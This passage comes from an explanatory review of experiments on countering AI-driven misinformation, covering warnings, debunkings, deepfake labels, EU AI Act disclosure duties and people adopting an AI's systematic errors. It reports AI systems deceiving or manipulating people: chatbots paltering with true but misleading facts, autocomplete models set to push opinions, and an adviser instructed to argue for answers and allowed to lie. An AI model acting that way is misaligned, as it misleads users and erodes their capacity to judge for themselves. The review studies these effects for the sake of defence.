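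*Paltering* is using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed in a conspiracy, but leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording. It could also leave out that a panel of scientists later rejected the committee's interpretation of that recording.

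Someone who checks the chatbot's statement will find it accurate. To correct the impression, they have to know about the later panel, realize it matters, and explain why the committee's conclusion no longer carries much weight. This takes more knowledge than spotting an invented document. The reader also has no reason to discard the original fact, so it can still support the theory.

In Study 3, belief also fell sizably after the debriefing, although the first chatbot had told few outright falsehoods, so the experiments do not show that paltering is impossible to correct. The written notice alone may have made people doubt what they had heard, or the correcting chatbot may have supplied missing context and argued against the theory more generally. Either explanation could also apply to Studies 1 and 2, so it is less certain that rebutting the specific false claims reduced belief there.

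### A warning about AI compared with a specific debunking

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested different countermeasures separately in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Participants read an article rather than talking to a chatbot. The article made a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote most of the article, and the researchers made some edits.

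The article named ChatGPT as its author for some readers and a human, Alex Kennedy, for others. A control group read a harmless text. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements about trickle-down economics. The article swayed readers in both experiments, and the named author made no detectable difference.

In the first experiment, one group read a 174-word warning that AI systems can reproduce human biases and produce false statements before reading the article. Another group saw the standard disclaimer from ChatGPT's website after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Neither message reduced the article's influence on readers' opinions.

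The warning reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but they still agreed with what this AI had told them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. Readers who suspect that something in an article is wrong, but can't tell what, have little basis for rejecting any particular claim.

The second experiment used a new article with seven arguments that included invented evidence. One cited a talk on how tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%, given by a nonexistent professor at a conference that never took place. This time the warning was longer and mentioned that AI tools can make up experts and statistics. A third group read a 77-word debunking after the article. The debunking stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and it summarized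 the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. A fourth group received both the warning and the debunking.

The debunking reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. The warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant (p = .071). The difference between the two reductions was well within the range of chance, so the experiment shows that the debunking had an effect but not whether it worked better than the warning.

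Only the combination of the two lowered agreement to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from the control group's. They describe this as eliminating the article's influence. The groups were about the same size, so the published test statistics show roughly how much of the influence remained after each treatment.

| What readers of the ChatGPT article received | Share of the article's effect that remained | Distinguishable from the control group? |
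|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 100% | Yes |
| Warning about AI before the article | About 70% | Yes |
| Debunking after the article | About 57% | Yes |
| Both | About 24% | No |

An estimated quarter of the effect remained after people received both the warning and the debunking. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the true figure could be anything from zero to a little over half. The combination removed about as much of the effect as the two treatments' separate effects add up to. There is no sign that either treatment made the other work better, though the experiment was too small to rule it out.

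The table may understate the misleading article's residual influence, because the control group read neither the article nor the criticisms of trickle-down economics. If the criticisms alone would have lowered agreement, a group that read only the criticisms would have scored below the control group, and the residual influence measured against that group would be larger.

The debunking may have been weak on its own because of flaws in this particular text rather than a general weakness of content corrections. It had only 77 words for seven arguments, and Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that it did not address them all. For instance, it never told readers that the professor was made up. The correcting chatbot in the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, had instructions to answer every false claim in detail. Many of the seven statements that participants rated were also closer to opinions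 than facts, such as whether lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit society. A person could accept that the evidence was fake and still find the idea appealing.

These results differ from those of Ecker and colleagues, who found that discrediting a source removed more than half of a false claim's effect. In their main experiment, readers learned about one researcher's undisclosed funding after hearing the claim, whereas readers in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues learned about the general failings of AI beforehand. Knowing that a researcher had a motive to mislead people about a drug gives readers a reason to reject the claim about that drug, but knowing that AI systems sometimes make mistakes gives them no more reason to reject one AI claim than another.

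### When an AI does the correcting

Any correction also has to overcome what people already think about the subject. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) had American participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. A supposed AI fact-checker then reported that gun ownership had not changed, so it could not explain the fall in crime. The original claim did not come from an AI system, so the experiments test AI only as a corrector.

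In the first study, 302 participants estimated how accurate such a fact-checker would be. The average guess was 70%, but individual guesses ran from 0 to 100%. After the correction, participants who were liberal and favored gun control still believed the claim more than others did. Participants' general trust in AI did not predict how much they believed it.

In the second study, the researchers told 1,072 participants that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. The higher figure reduced belief in the false claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also weakened the influence of people's politics. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of liberal and pro-gun-control views was associated with 0.43 points more belief when the stated accuracy was 67%, and 0.28 points more when it was 97%.

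Amaddio and colleagues interpret the pattern as bias, with people using the system's fallibility as an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome correction. That may be partly true, but a rational reader would show a similar pattern. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely. If a fact-checker that is right 67% of the time says the claim is false, Bayes' rule lowers their beliefs to about 66% and 11%. If the fact-checker is right 97% of the time, they end at about 11% and 1%. Prior opinion should therefore matter much less when the fact-checker is more accurate.

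This explanation does not easily account for how little the stated accuracy mattered. In the calculation, the more accurate fact-checker shrinks the gap between the two people from 55 points to 10, but in the experiment it reduced the influence of prior views by only about a third. Participants may not have believed the 97% figure. They rated that system's reliability at 4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.53 for the other system.

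The experiment also had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how much belief the fact-checker removed, and people who favor gun control might have found the claim plausible before they ever read it. Amaddio and colleagues point to their earlier studies with the same kind of material, in which the correlation between attitudes to gun control and belief in the uncorrected claim was .44. In the new study it was .34 after a correction from the 67% accurate system and .23 after one from the 97% accurate system. The lower correlations suggest that the corrections reduced the influence of prior opinion, although the comparison is between people from separate studies.

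Prior opinion also affected how people judged the fact-checker. In the second study, supporters of gun control rated it as less reliable than opponents did, particularly when they had read that it was 67% accurate. In the first study, which gave participants no accuracy figure, views on gun control did not predict reliability ratings. Learning that the system makes mistakes may have given people who disliked its answer a reason to reject it. A correction that people dislike could also make them less willing to listen to the same system next time.

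These data are from 2023, when the best automated fact-checkers were right about 65 to 75% of the time and the average participant's guess at their accuracy was close. People who now use much more capable systems every day may start from different expectations.

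## Experiments with warnings, labels and disclosures

In experiments, the effects of disclosures have ranged from nothing measurable to removing more than half of an AI system's influence. Disclosures take much less work than rebuttals, because a company can print the same sentence under every answer its system gives, while someone writing a rebuttal has to know which claims are false. A law can also require companies to print disclosures.

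### Biased autocomplete

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and five colleagues found no benefit in two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays about public issues. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had set the model to favor testing. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion of testing from 1 to 5, along with their views on unrelated topics included to disguise the study's purpose. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think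 about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the position the model was set to favor than people who had written alone, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who received the AI assistant's suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

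The researchers therefore expected people to resist the suggestions once they knew about the bias. They tested this in the second experiment, with 1,097 participants whose opinions they had measured weeks earlier. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. One group read a warning about the bias before writing, and another read a debriefing immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions toward the position the suggestions favored. The opinions of people who wrote without the assistant didn't shift.

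Science News compares the message to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, describes a more pointed message that told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. Either way, the message was about the assistant and didn't answer any of its arguments. The experiment may also have missed a small benefit, since the researchers divided participants among several groups.

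### Arguments that people wrote themselves

The disclosures may have failed because people had put the AI's arguments into their own essays. In the first experiment, a third group read the same arguments as a list, then wrote without autocomplete. Their opinions shifted less than those of the autocomplete users, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. The comparison is imperfect because the third group saw the arguments before writing rather than while writing.

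Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several older theories could explain how writing changes an attitude. People may adjust their opinion to match their essay because a mismatch feels uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may treat the essay as evidence of what they think, or the arguments they just wrote may come to mind more easily during the survey. The researchers didn't design the experiments to tell these explanations apart.

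In all these cases, a person who learns that the assistant was biased still has an essay full of reasons that seem like their own. Writing an explanation had a similar effect on students in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter experiments.

About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too, so typing the AI's words can't be essential to the effect. These users may have put the AI's ideas in their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough.

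*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests that someone can make a sensible decision about every suggestion and still end up with a one-sided essay. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could only judge the ideas that the assistant presented. Telling them about the bias doesn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out. The study wasn't a strict test of cause and effect, however.

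An earlier study by Naaman and others, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), did offer the missing arguments. The researchers later invited participants back, explained the study's method and findings, and linked to a nonpartisan overview of the pros and cons of social media, the topic of the essays. The 1,469 people who completed this debriefing spent a median of 109 seconds on it. The researchers asked them for comments, but these can't show whether the debriefing changed anyone's opinion.

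### A confession flagged as fake

A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-generated or AI-altered recording of someone doing or saying something they never did. Knowing that a recording is a deepfake is more useful than knowing that an assistant is biased. For example, if a video confession is the only evidence against someone, learning that the video is fake leaves no evidence against them.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether viewers reason this way. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. In it, a fictional local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words.

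Before watching, some participants in the second experiment read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both came with a short definition. The researchers also filmed a real version with an actor and gave some of its viewers the same warnings, so the specific warning was false in that case. Participants then answered on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

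| What participants saw | Is Carter guilty? | Is the video a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Confession inaudible, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 |

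Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. With the specific warning, the difference was 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the share of the effect that remained after the warning could be anything from about a tenth to two thirds.

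In the first experiment, people who had read the specific warning also rated Carter guiltier than the control group did (0.87 compared with −0.40) and less suitable for public office. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among viewers who received no warning, 88% judged her guilty because of what they saw in the video, compared with 56% of those who received the specific warning.

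Some viewers didn't believe the warning, but this explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky counted people who said the video was "maybe" a deepfake along with those who said "probably" or "definitely", so some of the 52 may have doubted that it was. When they explained why they thought the video was fake, more of them pointed to visual flaws than to the warning, so they seem to have checked the warning against what they could see.

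The experiments also have a limitation that Clark and Lewandowsky call "nested fiction". Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging an invented man by a fake video inside an invented story. Some may have answered as filmgoers do when they call a character a murderer while knowing that nobody died. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it. People might discount a flagged video of a real politician more than the participants discounted the video of Carter.

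The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did, even though it didn't make people any more likely to think that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that it made people wary of video in general. It also lowered the guilt rating for the real confession, so they recommend against using such warnings. The specific warning may be better than the averages suggest, because 47% of people who received it judged Carter guilty from the deepfake, compared with 63% of those who received the general one. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

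A specific warning that falsely called Carter's real confession a deepfake also lowered the guilt rating, by 0.89 points. Someone caught on camera could therefore gain by claiming the recording is a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

### Discrediting a witness who does not exist

A flagged video still has some influence on viewers. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether a warning works better when viewers also have a reason to distrust the person in the video. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom.

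In two experiments, participants read a short file about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. A control group read only the file. Some viewers also read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

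In the first experiment, the researchers gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version more reliable and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings after watching it. British listeners may notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar.

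The second experiment used a voiceover that introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The bad reputation lowered the guilt ratings, but it also made the warning much less effective. Together, the bad reputation and the warning reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with the doctor and no warning.

This overlap makes sense because, if the video is fake, the woman never made the accusation and her convictions don't matter. Her reputation can only influence people who think the video might be real, and they are the same people the warning is meant to reach. By contrast, Ecker and colleagues discredited a real source and also corrected the claim, which gave readers two separate reasons for doubt.

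Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation persisted because it filled a gap in the story. The file describes a crash and a driver who fled, and only the woman names a suspect. The warning removes that suspect without offering another. The story about John and his supposed affair left little to explain, which may be why retractions worked better there.

The warning about the deepfake video's content also led people to rate the voiceover as less reliable, although the voiceover was meant to be outside commentary.

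### Labels on accurate messages

Many proposed labels say only that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and others nothing about the author.

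The messages moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their views moved about as far as those of people who saw no label (an estimated difference of 0.11 points, with a 95% range from −1.73 to 1.96). The label is therefore unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of the messages' effect. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced persuasion compared with a human label.

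Sensible readers had little reason to give the label more weight, since it called the AI an expert and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand. The experiment shows that people don't reject an argument merely because an AI made it, but it doesn't show how they would treat a label on a false message. The data are from 2024, and public opinion of AI may have changed since.

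Labels can make people think less of a source without making it much less persuasive. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compares people who were told they were talking to an AI with people who were told they were talking to a human. Those who saw the AI label found the conversation less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and more threatening to their freedom, but the chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs. Clark and Lewandowsky mention a 2025 study by Wittenberg and colleagues in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it.

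A label that makes people doubt AI text can also mislead them. The Debrief, a science news site, describes an experiment in which 433 people rated health posts on topics such as food safety and heart disease. Some posts carried a notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false posts seem more credible. A label with both effects is worse than no label, though it is unclear how often this happens outside this one experiment.

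In ordinary use, people may not notice the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, only 41.5% of the participants given an AI-attributed text could later identify its source correctly. The attribution had no significant overall effect, but readers who knew about the AI attribution were somewhat less willing to share the information.

### A warning with a political direction

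In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that a message about the source made a chatbot less persuasive. Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold.

Before the conversation, a control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general message that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A fourth read a similar warning along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. For example, Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural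 fund. The page also showed a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, 0.93 points after the warning about training data, and 0.86 points after the warning that included Altman. The stronger warning therefore removed 28% of the chatbot's effect, with a 95% range of 16% to 40%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general message did.

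The warnings also made large changes of mind less common. Among people who had agreed strongly with their misconception, 34% of the control group abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning.

In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more rather than losing interest, which suggests that the warning worked by prompting them to argue back. When a chatbot openly argues for a position, people have something to argue against, and a warning beforehand gives them a reason to do so. Autocomplete doesn't openly present a position in this way, because its suggestions appear as possible endings to the writer's own sentences.

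The warning also appealed to participants' existing party loyalty. Telling people that a system favors the other party provokes them more than telling them that it is biased. Even with the stronger warning, the chatbot had nearly three quarters of its original effect.

### What the pooled studies measured

A 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium, found more support for warnings than most of these experiments did. It combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the most consistently effective countermeasure was giving people corrective information before the misinformation. Labels produced a modest reduction on average, but their effects varied widely.

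According to *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), this advance information includes short accounts of how AI systems produce text, reminders that they make mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy. The reductions ranged from 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the IPIE, add that a badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

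These are much the same messages that failed in other experiments. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. The meta-analysis reports effects on how accurate or credible people find the misinformation, whereas the general warning in the trickle-down experiment lowered trust in AI but not agreement with the article. Gallegos and colleagues cite research showing that people's ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily reflect how much it persuades them.

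A drop in credibility can also mean that people have become suspicious of everything. To check for this, researchers have to test the same warning on true content, as Clark and Lewandowsky did with the real confession. If belief in true and false statements falls equally, people haven't become any better at telling them apart.

The evidence is also limited because most of the pooled studies used fixed passages of text, which Valenzuela and Herasimenka expect to be less persuasive than chatbots. Most of the participants lived in the United States and Western Europe.

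### Why the results differ

The experiments used different topics, messages and measures, so no single comparison can show why some disclosures work better than others. But much of the pattern would make sense if a disclosure works when it tells people what to do with the specific content they saw or heard.

A deepfake label comes close to a content correction in this respect. A confession video contains one important claim, and a viewer who accepts the label knows not to count the video as evidence for it. When a notice warns that an assistant is biased, the writer still has to work out which arguments are weak and how the other side would have answered. An "AI-generated" label on an accurate policy message gives no reason to doubt it. The success of the general deepfake warning doesn't fit this explanation well, unless the warning made people more cautious about everything.

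Warnings are also more useful when people have another way to check the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the errors people adopted from an AI in image-classification tasks, where participants could look at the image themselves. Someone reading about tax policy or fracking usually can't check the AI's claims so directly.

Timing seems to matter less than one might expect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested both a warning and a debriefing, and neither helped, even though a warning gives people the chance to resist an argument as they read it instead of having to trace its influence afterwards. Ecker and colleagues tested a disclosure about a researcher's hidden funding, which helped even though it came after the false claim. A specific reason for doubt that comes late may therefore help more than a vague one that comes early. Williams-Ceci's team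 is now considering messages that appear alongside the biased suggestions as people write.

A disclosure that comes after a decision can have little effect even when it is specific. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, then learned which products were sponsored. They could then keep their book or take a cash bonus. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in one condition, which was not statistically significant, and by 3.2 points in another. These small drops don't necessarily mean that participants ignored the disclosure, since someone who still wants to read a book has no reason to give it up just because a seller paid to promote it.

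### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of disclosure, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) sets out the main ones. Companies that provide AI systems must design them to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks so that software can detect AI-generated or AI-altered content.

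Organizations that use AI systems must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, or when a system is being used to recognize their emotions or sort them by biometric data. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. AI systems already on the market by then had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking requirement. The extra time did not cover the other duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU adopted the extension in July, along with other changes, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

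All of these disclosures are about the source, so they don't require anyone to say whether a statement is true or which side of a debate a system favors. The duty to disclose deepfakes has the best experimental support for limiting false beliefs, although the experiments suggest that a flagged video will keep some of its influence. For ordinary persuasive text, Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that a label will change few opinions. It may still help people who want to know what they are reading or who would rather avoid AI-generated text.

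The rules would do little about the kind of influence that Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied. People who use autocomplete already know that they are using software, and telling them so doesn't reveal that it favors one side. If they review the essay and publish it, it doesn't need a label for readers either, because the duty to disclose AI-generated text doesn't apply when a human has reviewed it.

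## Experiments in which people carry an AI system's errors into later work

People can learn an error from an AI system even if the system never states it. Someone who sees hundreds of the system's answers may pick up the pattern behind them, including any consistent error, and apply it to new cases. Anyone who later tries to correct the error has no statement to quote, and the person who learned it may not know they have anything to unlearn.

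### A rule that nobody stated

Vicente and Matute made the tissue-sample task in their 2023 study easy enough for people to do well without help. Participants played clinicians checking the samples for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for the disease. The other half had the opposite rule, but this description uses the first. Everyone practiced on 12 samples and had to get at least five of the last six right before going on.

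The main task had 60 samples. People with AI help saw a label above each sample showing the simulated AI's answer, positive or negative. The labels were right for 50 samples, but the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark, were all wrongly labeled positive. In the first experiment, none of those ten appeared early on, so people had time to start trusting the labels. The 85 students with AI help misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten, while the 84 students without it misclassified 0.7.

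In the second experiment, all 199 people classified another 25 samples without any labels. On the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, people with AI help had made errors 35% of the time while they could see the labels and 18% of the time afterwards. People who never had help made errors 6% and 5% of the time in the same two phases. A little under half of the extra errors therefore persisted after the help ended. Individual results varied widely, which suggests that some people adopted the AI's error almost completely and others hardly at all.

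The new samples included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The instructions gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labeled any. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that its bias favored, compared with 2.2 for those who had not.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. Their answers on the evenly split samples suggest a new rule. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) notes that the AI's error can be described as a shift in the threshold between positive and negative. Suppose someone starts calling samples positive when more than 35% of the cells are dark, instead of more than 50%. They will misclassify samples with 40% dark cells and call evenly split ones positive, but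 they will still classify samples with 30% dark cells correctly. Participants' answers roughly fit this pattern, since they made almost no errors on samples with 30% dark cells. Someone whose threshold has shifted may still believe they are following the instructions, so repeating the instructions might not help.

Medical training may not prevent people from carrying an AI's errors into later work. The same paper describes a later experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students, whose unaided work reflected both the AI's correct guidance and its systematic error. Kwong and colleagues suspected a similar change in clinicians who used a real prediction model.

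### Knowing how to do the task was not enough

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had done a task well alone still made many more errors when an AI got it wrong. The 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and about half worked alone first. While alone, this group made errors on only 7% of the samples that the AI would later get wrong. With the AI, their error rate on such samples rose to 37%, the same as among people who had started with the AI.

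People who started with the AI made errors 37% of the time with its help and 33% afterwards, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the extra errors therefore persisted, compared with less than half in the second experiment. This may be because the AI was now wrong on ten of 40 samples instead of ten of 60, so people saw its mistake more often relative to its correct answers. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

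About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Many therefore knew how to do the task and knew that the AI made mistakes, but still followed it when it was wrong.

### Warnings before the task

Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning would help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, published in April 2026. All three experiments used the same kind of task, with 60 samples followed by 25 more without AI help. In the first experiment, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, they used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased.

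The table shows how often people made errors on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment combine two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people received | People | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the next 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI help, no information about errors | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | AI help, "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI help, "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
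| 2 | AI help, no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI help, general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | AI help, no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI help, general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI help | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, but the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. When people worked without the AI, the remaining differences could be due to chance. Reading "80% correct", which conveys the same information, had no statistically reliable effect.

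The people who received no information estimated afterwards that 22% of the AI's advice had been wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's, but they had followed the wrong advice most often.

The general warning cut errors roughly in half in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. On this easy task, people helped by the biased AI made errors about eight times as often as people working alone, even after reading the warning.

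After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, people who had read the warning no longer differed significantly from people who had never had AI help, while people who hadn't read it still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the acquired bias. However, the difference between those who had and hadn't read the warning was not significant, and those who had read it still made errors at more than twice the rate of people who had never had AI help (15% versus 6%). Combining the second and third experiments gives stronger evidence. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the warning lowered later errors from about 26% to 14%, a reduction with a 95% range of 5 to 18 percentage points.

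The warnings had less effect on how people treated ambiguous cases. In the first two experiments, people who had received information about errors were about as likely as the others to classify evenly split samples in the direction of the AI's bias.

Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. In their own first experiment, the information about errors didn't make people worse at classifying samples that the AI got right. But people could classify those samples easily without the AI, so ignoring good advice would barely have lowered their accuracy.

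### Drifting toward a biased AI

The tissue experiments used an AI with a built-in bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also examines how an AI can pick up a slight human bias, enlarge it and pass it on to other people.

The researchers first asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces, each group shown for half a second, and judge whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time.

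The model seems to have enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a three-point bias added, it learned a bias of the same size. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it called every group of faces sad. With no other pattern to learn, it could best predict the training data by always giving the slightly more common answer.

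Another 50 people worked with the biased model. They first judged faces on their own for 150 trials, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they answered, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers drifted from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave each initial answer before seeing the model's, so they must have learned its bias from earlier trials.

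People who saw answers from human partners showed no such drift. They answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time at baseline and 51.5% with their partners, a difference that chance could easily explain. After a disagreement, they changed their answer 11% of the time, compared with 33% for people who worked with the model.

The human partners were less biased than the model, and participants also knew they were human, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Glickman and Sharot separated them by swapping the labels. When people saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person, their "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% to 55.3%. When they saw human answers but thought they came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the answers and the belief that an AI had produced them contributed to the drift.

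In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points on average. After people saw its answers, their own estimates became about 2 points more biased than at baseline. Another 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm, and for longer, and became about 5 points more biased. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate by a similar relative amount, but they thought it had influenced them much more than the biased one had. People who underestimate a system's influence may see little reason to look for it in their own judgment.

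Each of the 120 people worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms in varying orders. The published averages combine all the orders, so they can't show whether people who used the accurate algorithm after the biased one recovered from the bias.

Both tasks measured people's judgment while they were still working with the AI. A third experiment, with 100 participants, tested people when they were no longer viewing the AI's output. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after looking at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of the pictures. Participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards. There was no significant change among people who saw abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long any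 of these effects last.

### Finding out whether the adviser was right

Unlike the warnings in the tissue experiments, *ground-truth feedback* shows people which answers were wrong, by giving them the right answer from a source other than the AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In these experiments, people could carry over their trust in an adviser from one question to the next, even when the questions were unrelated.

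Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the adviser, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for some people and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Everyone who talked with the adviser had read that it "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

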